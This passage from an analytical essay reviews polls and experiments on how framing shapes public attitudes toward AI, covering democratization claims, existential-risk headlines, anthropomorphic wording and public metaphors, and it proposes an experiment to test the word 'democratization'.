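Some polls have measured opinions related to the claims about democratization, though not opinions about open models. In July 2025, Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters for the Napolitan News Service (2025), and 59% said AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7% expected it to narrow the gap.

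These answers suggest that the public doubts that AI is spreading power, but they don't show whether people think open release would help. Pollsters would have to ask that directly. Advocates could see the doubts as a reason to publish models, and critics could see them as evidence that people don't believe the promise that power will spread.

The claim about innovation has been tested better. In the summer of 2025, University of Maryland researchers surveyed 1,202 adults about proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties favored all five domestic proposals (University of Maryland, 2025). People can therefore find an argument convincing without changing what they want the government to do, so a poll that measures only whether an argument is convincing may exaggerate its influence.

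### Articles about benefits and dangers

Some experiments test whole articles. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* describes a German experiment in which 862 people read a news-style article about AI that stressed either progress or risks. The version that stressed progress led to more trust in AI. The researchers compared the two versions with each other, so the progress version may have raised trust, the risk version may have lowered it, or both.

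Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they reported three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

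The experiment with headlines is good evidence that worry about extinction doesn't crowd out worry about discrimination or fraud among ordinary readers, who can worry about both at once. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so extinction could still crowd out the other issues on their agendas. An experiment with headlines can't show whether it does.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their views before and after reading a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works.

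The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if opinions changed ÷ probability of the data if they did not

The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both count as very strong evidence that the answers changed, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the change. Even a small change can produce a huge factor if the answers are consistent enough.

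The experiment also doesn't prove that the packet caused the changes, because it had no comparison group that read something else. This is a bigger problem for the result on safety testing. The question about society was the same before and after the reading, but the questions about safety testing were different, and everyone got them in the same order. The second set may therefore have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of what people had read.

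A single reading session probably made people gloomier about AI, which gives some support to Jensen Huang's complaint that warnings of doom scare people. This does not show whether such reading would put anyone off investing or studying software engineering. The evidence was also inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, although that is the fear people usually associate with doomers.

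### Changing the words but not the facts

Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet as a side test. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI as if it were human (anthropomorphic language) changes what people think. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy, and wrote two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

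They recruited 200 people for each of the four packets and excluded those who did badly on a reading test, which left 718. For each question, they calculated the effect of the human-like wording as a difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

This removes any change that both groups would have shown anyway, which the Doomsday test could not do. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is to blame when AI does harm and whether AI will replace human workers. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favored no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

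This suggests that a loaded word need not change people's minds. But the German researchers found that describing AI in machine-like terms increased trust, so small changes of wording may affect some attitudes and not others. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated exposure could have an effect that one session does not.

Another reason the result may not carry over to "open source" or "democratization" is that participants read seven or eight pages and had to pass a test on them, so they had plenty of facts to judge by. A label probably matters more to someone who reads only the headline.

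### The public's own metaphors

Participants in the public debate compare AI models to mathematics or weapons, but other people have their own comparisons. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans each month to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected nearly 11,800 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including tool, brain, god and thief.

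The researchers then used language models to score each answer. They measured human-likeness, for instance, by calculating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" scores higher than "AI is a library". Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34%, and warmth, meaning how friendly and well-meaning AI seemed, rose by 41%.

The metaphors and these scores together accounted for about 21% of the differences in how much people trusted AI. People who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The comparison may have made them distrustful, or people who already distrusted AI may have chosen an unflattering comparison. The study can't show which explanation is right because the metaphors were not assigned at random.

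Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers assigned people metaphors for different subjects. People who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favor rehabilitation than people who read about it as a "beast". The same method would show whether calling a model "math" makes people more willing to let companies publish it. The answers to "AI is like" can't show this, because people were thinking about AI in general and not about who should have a copy of a model.

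### How to test "democratization"

None of these experiments tested "democratization", the choice between open and closed, or the word "doomer". Experiments on these frames seem to be rare, if any exist. An experiment on "democratization" would be fairly simple to run.

Researchers could write a short news story about a fictional company that has published a model's weights. Every reader would learn that anyone with suitable machines can download and change the model, that the training data is secret, and that the company can't take the model back. The company's explanation would vary at random:

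- **First group:** The release "democratizes AI".
- **Second group:** The release "makes AI more widely available".
- **Third group:** The company gives no reason.

The story shouldn't say who controls the next version of the model, because the researchers would want to know what readers assume. Afterwards, the researchers would ask readers whether the company was right to publish, whether the government should test such models first, and whether the public has any say in what the company does next.

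The comparison between the first two groups matters most. If Seger and colleagues are right that "democratization" implies public consent, more people in the first group than in the second should think that the public has a say. If the first group likes the release more but is no more likely to think this, the company is benefiting from democracy's good reputation, but the word isn't misleading anyone about the facts. If the two groups answer alike, critics have probably worried too much about this word.

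Suppose about half the readers of the plain version approve of the release, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

or roughly 4,700 for all three. That is far more than Hou and colleagues had in each group, but less than half the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

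Half of each group could also read a critic's warning that criminals might use the model, which would make the test more realistic because people usually see both sides in the news. The researchers could ask the same questions again two weeks later to see whether any effect lasts. They could also try wording from the July 2026 letter, in which Nvidia and the other signatories promised Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on".

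With small changes, the same story could test the other frames. To test "doomer", the story would attribute the critic's warning either to "AI doomers" or to "researchers who think AI could cause a catastrophe", and readers would rate how believable it is. To test the contrast between open and closed, some readers would choose between publishing a model and keeping it private, while others could also choose to release it in stages or share it only with approved researchers. Answers to the data center questions suggest that many people would take a middle option if offered one.
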